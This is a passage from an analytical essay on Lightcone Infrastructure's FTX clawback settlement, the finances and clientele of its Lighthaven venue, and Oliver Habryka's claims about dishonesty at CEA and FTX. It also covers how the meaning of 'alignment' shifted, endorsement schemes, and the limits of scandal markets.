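
The estate demanded almost $5 million. Habryka replied that about $4 million of this was grants received during 2022. He said Lightcone had spent almost all of that money by the time FTX failed, mostly on the offices, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The rest was the deposit, which he said Lightcone had never owned. Lightcone had offered about $700,000 to $900,000 to settle, and the estate had refused without making a counter-offer.

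Other users of the EA Forum asked why someone who had written so much about the harm done by FTX had not returned the money. They pointed out that the British and American arms of Effective Ventures, CEA's parent organisation, had paid the estate as much as they received from FTX in 2022. Habryka answered that Lightcone had run out of money by early 2023 and that Open Philanthropy had declined his request for funds to repay creditors. He admitted ignoring some of the estate's letters in 2023 because every lawyer he interviewed had told him to wait, advice he now thought was something of a mistake. He also thought the law treated charities unfairly. One commenter disagreed, arguing that a charity at least got some good work out of the money, while FTX's victims got nothing.

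The two sides later settled. Tallinn and an organisation called SFC provided $1.7 million towards the cost. If that covered the whole settlement, the estate recovered about a third of its claim and roughly twice what Lightcone first offered. The money was partly an advance on future donations, as Tallinn expected to pay only half of what his Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million. The 2022 grants were therefore still reducing Lightcone's income years later.

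Part of the dispute was whether FTX had paid for the hotel, and both sides had a legal interest in the answer. By Habryka's figures, Tallinn's loan paid for the building and FTX only guaranteed the deal. But FTX's grants covered much of Lightcone's other spending that year, leaving it more of its other money for the hotel. Habryka also conceded later that nobody would have taken such a risk without FTX. Donors took more risks when they expected FTX's funding to continue.

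### Lighthaven and its accounts

Lightcone renovated the inn and opened it as Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet for conferences and residential programmes. It has 10 to 20 permanent users, including Lightcone's own staff, which is far fewer than the offices had, and most visitors pay. Pace had suggested something similar when the offices closed, a continuous festival of events and workshops with perhaps a small office attached. Outside organisations run almost all of the events. Lightcone organised only two in 2025, a conference for bloggers that drew more than 600 people and a month-long residency in which 41 writers published something every day.

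A reader of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* asked why Lightcone now prioritized a venue that looked like a more expensive version of something it had considered harmful. Habryka answered that people who pay have less reason to flatter their hosts, that he felt good about everyone Lighthaven supported long-term, and that its events brought in people from outside the old circle. He addressed the complaints about hierarchy better than the fear of speeding up a harmful network. Lighthaven's largest client in 2025 was MATS, the successor to the training programme whose long stays Pace had questioned.

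Rentals have grown quickly. In June 2023 Habryka expected about $1 million from them over the following year. In 2025 Lighthaven earned about $3.2 million and spent $3.6 million, including the $1 million in interest, which left donors to cover about $400,000. About $300,000 of the spending was property tax. Lightcone has applied for an exemption, and the refund would bring the venue close to breaking even. But MATS, which brought in about $1.2 million over five months, is moving to its own building. Habryka still expected revenue to rise by $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026, because most other clients pay more per day than MATS.

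Lightcone's other projects, including LessWrong, used another $1.7 million of donations in 2025, and Lightcone also had to pay $1 million of unpaid interest from 2024. In the December 2025 appeal, Habryka wrote that Lightcone needed $2 million. He expected to shut it down and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million and had no firm promises of more. The team was still changing LessWrong's rules and software in 2026, so Lightcone did not close immediately.

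Habryka also estimated what Lightcone had lost by choosing the hotel over the offices. The renovation cost $7 million to $8 million in total. He set aside the $3.5 million that the mortgage covered and $1.2 million that bought a neighbouring property, which Lightcone still owns. That left about $3 million, paid by grants from SFF and Open Philanthropy. Lighthaven had also lost about $1.5 million in operation, while the offices would have cost about $2 million over the same period:

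$3 million + $1.5 million − $2 million = $2.5 million

The result depends mainly on what the property is worth. Habryka valued it at $20 million, the size of the mortgage, because he thought another owner could also run it as a venue for weddings or company events. He admitted that most buyers would turn it back into an ordinary hotel and might pay only $15 million. At that price, the net cost rises to $7.5 million. On the other hand, his $2 million figure for the offices may be too low, since they had been costing about $1.4 million a year. The estimate also depends on the assumption that an office and an event venue are equally useful, which is the assumption that most needs evidence.

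He did have some evidence from how Lightcone priced events for organisations it already knew. It asked each client for the most it would pay, worked out the extra cost of hosting the event, and charged halfway between the two. On average, clients valued an event at twice its extra cost. A client whose event added $100 in costs would therefore value it at $200 and pay $150, so the value is a third higher than the price. Habryka applied this ratio to the $3.1 million he projected in event revenue for 2025 and got about $4.1 million, which is more than the venue cost to run. Clients could get a lower price by understating what they would pay, so the true value may be higher. The figure measures only what the venue is worth to its clients, so someone who thinks the clients' work is useless or harmful should not count it as a benefit.

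### Who may rent the venue

Some critics object to the clients. In June 2024 the Guardian covered the lawsuit and reported that influential figures from effective altruism and related movements had met startup founders and politicians at Lighthaven, along with people linked to eugenics and scientific racism. The Center for Genetics and Society reposted the article.

Mikhail Samin, who advised people not to donate to Lightcone, argued that it could use its resources in ways the community would not endorse. He said he knew donors who regretted giving after they learned more about its policies. The venue is a clear example of this problem, because a donor who supports Lightcone out of fear of AI also helps maintain a building that other people can rent for work the donor opposes.

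Habryka reprinted Samin's summary in the December 2025 appeal. He defended Lighthaven in general by saying that it selects its users more carefully than the offices did, that it is also less closed off, and that he was glad of the contact between his own circle and neighbouring ones. The claims of selectivity and openness are in tension, because a venue that selects its clients has to answer for whom it accepts, while one open to all paying customers bears little responsibility for their opinions.

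The pricing gives him a stronger reply. Even an unwelcome client who pays more than the extra cost of an event helps to cover the mortgage and reduces the amount that donors have to give. But under Lightcone's formula the client keeps half of the gain, so a donor who thinks that client is dangerous could reasonably prefer an empty building.

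## Dishonesty in effective altruism and proposed remedies

Habryka closed the offices because he no longer trusted the network they served, and some of that distrust dated from his time at CEA. He told Filan that he left CEA after being depressed for about a year and a half, and that, looking back, the culture there seemed to him like a precursor of what happened at FTX. He said that people took "really quite extreme deceptive action" and that colleagues and board members hardly reacted.

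### The claims about CEA

In 2016 CEA merged with Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Habryka recalled that CEA announced the merger and largely carried it out in the week of EA Global, the movement's main conference. His best guess was that somebody had picked the week when people with objections would be busiest, so that CEA could still say it had listened to them.

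Habryka withdrew this accusation in October 2023, after talking to William MacAskill, the philosopher who led CEA at the time. In a comment on Filan's *Podcast with Oli Habryka on LessWrong / Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023), the EA Forum post announcing the episode, he wrote that MacAskill had set the date himself and was fairly confident that tactics played no part in the choice. Habryka still held that the merger had surprised his own team almost completely, because two senior colleagues had kept a lot of information from them, but he now thought the timing was more likely an accident.

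Only MacAskill can say what his motive was, but the dates are public. MacAskill (2016) announced the merger in *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism* on 23 July, about two weeks before the conference, and wrote that the teams would work as one from then on. The EA Newsletter (2016) reported the merger on 4 August, the day before the conference, which may be what Habryka remembered. Habryka was also helping to organise the conference, which drew 1,052 people (Centre for Effective Altruism, *CEA update, August 2016*, 2016), so he must have had little time for the merger in late July.

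Habryka also told Filan that MacAskill was chief executive mostly in name while he promoted his books, and that the chief operating officer did most of the job for over a year. He said she told him she had hidden this from the rest of the staff because they might have interfered with her plans. In October 2023 he retracted the part about MacAskill. When MacAskill had seemed absent, he had in fact been working on the merger, reorganising staff, raising money, getting CEA into the start-up programme Y Combinator and doing outreach for his book *Doing Good Better*. MacAskill had also made many decisions that Habryka had blamed on other managers.

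Habryka did not retract his account of the conversation with the chief operating officer, though she can hardly have been doing most of the chief executive's job when MacAskill was doing it himself. Part of the confusion may be about dates. In his July 2016 post, MacAskill wrote that he was becoming chief executive, now that publicity for the book was dying down, and that she would remain chief operating officer. If Habryka was thinking of the months before that, MacAskill did not yet hold the role.

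His claims about Leverage Research, which started the conference series that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) turned into EA Global, are better supported. Habryka said that some people at CEA lived with Leverage's staff, got food and housing from Leverage and had a manager there who assessed their work. He said that they lied to colleagues about this and that insiders called them "spies". CEA confirms in *Mistakes we've made* that a few people worked on projects for both organisations at once and that the cooperation divided CEA's staff. It adds that Leverage and a sister organisation provided the venue and much of the teaching for the Pareto Fellowship, a 2016 programme for promising students, some of whom had not expected this. An earlier version of the page did not mention Leverage, and a reader wrote to CEA to ask why. CEA has not confirmed that anyone lied about working for both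 organisations.

On the same page, the Centre for Effective Altruism admits to conduct that supports Habryka's account more directly. When tickets for the 2016 conference sold badly, CEA advertised fake deadlines and sent emails in the names of people who had not checked the contents. It now calls these messages dishonest. A different team from Habryka's handled the promotion. CEA also admits that in 2017 and 2018 it made its donation platform, EA Funds, look better than it was, partly by lowering the standard for success after the fact. It had five chief executives or executive directors between 2016 and 2019, and it says the board did not always oversee them closely enough. An organisation has little reason to invent such faults, so CEA did mislead outsiders in those years. The evidence that its managers deceived their own staff still comes mostly from Habryka's memory.

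### FTX as evidence

In the comments on the episode, Habryka wrote that CEA became much less deceptive after its leadership changed, though it was still "not very high-integrity". He first wrote that Open Philanthropy had dismissed several people, then corrected himself and said that one trustee had done this mostly alone. Another commenter said the trustee intervened in December 2018. FTX opened the following year, so CEA's worst habits could have contributed to FTX's fraud only if they continued after the leadership change or had already spread elsewhere.

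When Filan asked whether such deception was still common, Habryka pointed to FTX. Filan would not have called FTX an EA organisation, because its purpose was to let people trade cryptocurrency derivatives. Habryka answered that FTX also did political advocacy and ran the Future Fund, whose staff spent about half their time in FTX's offices in the Bahamas. He thought Bankman-Fried could have pushed through or blocked any grant. Filan had imagined the fund as more separate, and disclosed that the organisation had paid for him to take a trip to the Bahamas.

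This is a good argument that the fund belonged to FTX, but it does not show that EA culture produced the fraud there. How EA leaders treated Bankman-Fried, who sat on CEA's board until 2019, is more relevant. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, published the month after the interview, drew on documents from the period and on seven people familiar with the matter. It reported that, starting in 2018, people warned the leaders that he was unethical, duplicitous and negligent as head of his trading firm, Alameda Research, and that the leaders apparently dismissed the warnings. That resembles the apathy Habryka described at CEA. However, a former Alameda employee replied in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that the effective altruists who quit before FTX existed could not have had first-hand knowledge of its improper relationship with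 Alameda.

The formal inquiries dealt with narrower questions. Effective Ventures, CEA's parent organisation, hired the law firm Mintz, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Robinson (2023) reported in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* that Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the criminal fraud. Halperin (2023) confirmed this summary and added that three witnesses at Bankman-Fried's trial said only they and he had known. Effective Ventures withheld the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. Robinson acknowledged that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern.

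*Charity Inquiry* (2024), by the Charity Commission for England and Wales, found that the trustees of the British arm acted quickly and diligently once FTX collapsed. Their controls had been weak before then. Two trustees also had roles at FTX's charities, and it was not always clear for whom they were acting. Until October 2022, new trustees did not have to declare such conflicts, though the regulator found no evidence that anyone had acted against the charity's interests. Neither inquiry established whether leaders tolerated dishonesty, so Habryka's thesis remains plausible, but nobody has properly tested it.

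### What "AI alignment" came to mean

Habryka also accused OpenAI of deceptive practices, which he described more as "memetic warfare" than as fraud. Over the previous two years, he said, OpenAI had used its publicity to present its models as aligned and as examples of progress in AI safety. He thought this had changed what people meant by "aligned" and "AI safety" before anyone had properly checked the claims. Readers who apply the new meanings to an older document may think it supports work that its author never had in mind.

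He cited no particular statement by OpenAI, and he put some of the blame on his own side. He recalled that around 2015 people wanted a name for the problem of AI killing everyone that wouldn't alarm anybody. They chose terms that sound ordinary at first, and newcomers find out only later that the subject is human extinction. He called this a bit of a "bait and switch".

The admission weakens his complaint. If alignment means making AI systems do what people intend, a chatbot that follows instructions better is more aligned. The dispute is about whether such progress carries over to systems powerful enough to be dangerous. Because "alignment" is vague, a company can report that its chatbots behave better and leave readers to infer that extinction has become less likely.

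### Errors that form a pattern

Filan then asked how one would make humanity more rational, starting from scratch. Habryka began with a hypothesis from a former head of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) that "credit allocation" is among the things the world gets most badly wrong. He thought this was closely related to how hard people find it to talk about deception at all.

Suppose someone makes a mistake in each of three conversations and concedes each time to good counterarguments. Habryka would like to be able to say that all three mistakes leaned the same way, as if the person were protecting some conclusion without mentioning it. He said this always leads to terrible conversations unless trust is extremely high, because people hear it as a claim that they are stupid or lying. Proving that one's motives are sound is much harder than defending a belief with evidence, and an angry denial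 looks like further bias. The accuser may also be wrong, because if honest mistakes are equally likely to lean either way, all three will favour a person's preferred conclusion one time in eight by chance, and more often if the accuser chooses which conversations to count.

Filan pointed out that the Sequences are themselves about systematic bias. Habryka said reading them had made him less angry about other people's errors and more curious. He could now discuss whether he did things mainly to impress others, but he still couldn't have that conversation with his family.

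He cited Bridgewater, the investment firm founded by Ray Dalio, as an organisation that tries to make such criticism normal. He said employees use a phone app to rate one another on 40 to 80 qualities, often during a talk. A speaker might get a poor mark for bullshitting and a good one for combining idealism with practicality. Because everyone gets so many marks, a single bad one need not lead to an argument about whether the person should stay. The software gives more weight to ratings from people who score well on the quality they are rating.

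Filan wondered whether people are good at rating, and noted that in a conversation they can at least give reasons, which others can criticise. The weighting does not solve this, because the software infers who has good judgement from the ratings themselves. If employees start by overrating their bosses, their bosses' opinions will count for more. Habryka wasn't sure the app was a good idea either. As with the hospitals he had mentioned earlier, he expected people with status to put pressure on any process for judging them.

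### Badges and boards

Habryka had the same worry about a proposal, made after FTX collapsed, to give cards to ten high-integrity people in EA so that everyone would know whom to trust. He said this would have made the situation much worse. The cards would be useless unless people cared who held them, and in that case anyone who wanted money or influence would try to win over a holder, since one endorsement would be enough. Anyone who doubted the endorsed person would then have to challenge the whole institution.

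An outcome between these two is possible. An endorsement is worth capturing only if its benefits exceed what it takes to obtain it, so a badge that people trust moderately, and that holders can lose, might survive. What the badge certifies also matters, because a bank account is easier to inspect than someone's character. In the comments on *Quick update on leaving the board of EV* (2024), one participant suggested that charities insist on outside assurances before accepting large sums from certain donors. Another point in the discussion was that a competent auditor should soon notice a company mixing customers' money with its own. But FTX did have auditors, who gave no opinion on its internal controls in their reports for 2021.

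Habryka said he had seen a board fail in the way he feared. CFAR was tired of handling disputes in the Bay Area community, so it set up a separate board to investigate and mediate them. By his account, one person won over the board's members almost at once, and the board then dismissed complaints about that person. The interview contains only his side. He thought personnel departments often have the same weakness because they influence hiring and firing, and cited advice on the technology site Hacker News never to talk to them. Comments there are a poor sample, since people with bad experiences have more reason to post.

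### Scandal markets

Without badges or boards, people rely on rumour. In the 2024 discussion under *Quick update on leaving the board of EV*, one commenter compared this to a bank whose main defence against fraud is hoping its executives hear about it, and therefore saw little use in investigating who had heard what about Bankman-Fried. Habryka thought an investigation would be useful because, in his view, EA's leaders still relied on rumour and would not look for anything better until someone showed how it had failed. Another participant objected that "rumour" was a misleading word for former colleagues' reports of dishonesty they had seen themselves.

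Scandal markets are meant to turn private suspicions into a public estimate. Traders buy shares that pay out if a named person is exposed for serious wrongdoing, and the price rises as they come to think this more likely. Just after FTX collapsed, the forecaster Nathan Young created markets on powerful people in EA. Several people soon asked him to take them down because they found the markets stressful and thought they could only lose reputation from them, and he agreed. They had a point, since an honest person gains little when the price falls from 2% to 1% but may lose a lot if it rises.

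Scott Alexander defended the idea in *Mantic Monday* (November 2022) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. After a scandal, he wrote, associates ask how they could possibly have known, while victims say that the warning signs were obvious. A market that had stood at 1% would vindicate the associates, while one at 66% would vindicate the victims. He worried that someone could manipulate a market with few traders, so he tried to manipulate one about the head of the site that hosted these markets, with the man's permission. He moved the price from 4% to 95% with play money worth about $2, but it returned to 4% within 40 minutes. Alexander admitted that a real attacker might be subtler. A push from 4% to 10% would be harder to notice than a jump to 95%, so it might last much longer and still do harm.

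Habryka was interested in scandal markets but had a more basic doubt about them. As he put it, people create a financial instrument and then slap on a label saying that it measures how likely something is. But a share's value also depends on the exact payout rule, whether the site will still exist, and how useful money will be if the bet pays.

For example, suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, and a share pays $1 if it does. If there is also an independent 10% chance that the site never pays, the share is worth only 18 cents:

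$1 × 0.20 × 0.90 = $0.18

A share that pays if the event does not happen is worth 72 cents for the same reason. Together the two shares are worth 90 cents, and dividing 18 by 90 gives back the 20%. But this works only if the risk of non-payment is the same whether or not the event happens. Anyone who had used FTX to bet that FTX would fail would have lost their money despite being right.

The payout rule can distort the meaning of a price much more than fees can. On Manifold, a play-money site, traders could bet on whether evidence would emerge that the Future Fund's staff had suspected fraud at FTX. The answer was No unless traders could see material evidence, even if the question's creator privately believed that the staff had been suspicious. A No would therefore reflect what came out more than what the staff thought. One Manifold user estimated that a fee of about 3.5% on a trade at 50%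 could leave the price up to 1.8 percentage points off in either direction, because correcting it would not be worth the fee.

Good rules for deciding a prediction market are hard to write. Habryka watched Lagerros spend almost a year trying to define what it would mean for graphics chips to get cheaper, and eventually give up. One difficulty was that a new chip might do twice as many operations at once, but hardly any software could take advantage of this. Scandals are even harder to define. Astral Codex Ten points out that few sexual assault cases reach court, so a market on whether someone will be convicted could stay low even if many people know the person is an offender. If one person's judgement decides the market instead, traders have to guess what that person will decide, and a high price might influence the decision.

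Habryka had learned to be cautious from the stock market in 2020. He tried to work out from prices how long investors expected the pandemic to last, and could not understand why shares rose so soon after falling. He later concluded that investors had foreseen huge government spending. Someone who correctly expected a long pandemic and bet against shares would have lost money. Filan objected that share prices are supposed to reflect companies' expected revenue, so they were never a direct forecast of the pandemic. He also noted that it was hard to bet large sums on prediction markets, so fewer people had a reason to correct a wrong price.

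The American elections of November 2022 offer some support for this. A week beforehand, PredictIt, which capped bets at $800 per question, gave the Republicans a 73% chance of taking the Senate. Polymarket, which had no cap, gave them 65%, and the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave them 49%. The Republicans did not take the Senate. One result isn't enough to tell which forecast was best, but Astral Codex Ten names the cap as the obvious explanation for PredictIt's consistent lean towards the Republicans. People have even less reason to correct a scandal market that trades in play money. There may not be much demand for such markets either. The LessWrong user scrooge mcduck, who later offered markets for detecting fraud, was stunned by how little interest effective altruists showed.

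### Something to fall back on

Habryka had also come to think that people reason better when they have a good "BATNA", a negotiation term for the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. People who can walk away and still have a home, an income and friends have less to fear from an attack and less reason to go along with a lie. This last suggestion did not require anyone to judge anyone else. The arrangement he described at Leverage was the reverse of a good BATNA, because people who depend on an organisation for food and housing are badly placed to expose it.

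He saw a limit to the remedy. If an employee joined a start-up to transform personal finance, other people can make sure they won't starve when it fails, but nobody can offer them another way to transform personal finance. The more they care about the mission, the more anxious they will be about losing it, and organisations with a mission want to hire such people. So a good fallback does more for an employee who fears losing their salary than for one who would deceive people to save the cause.

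Filan had prompted this discussion by asking how to get credit allocation right. A reader of the transcript objected that nobody explained what BATNAs have to do with credit, and could not see how deception was connected to it either. If allocating credit means deciding who deserves praise, money and power for what has happened, there may be a link, because deception is a way to get more than one's share, and people with something to fall back on risk less by being honest about who did what. But Habryka did not say this, and he never argued that credit allocation is what the world gets most wrong.
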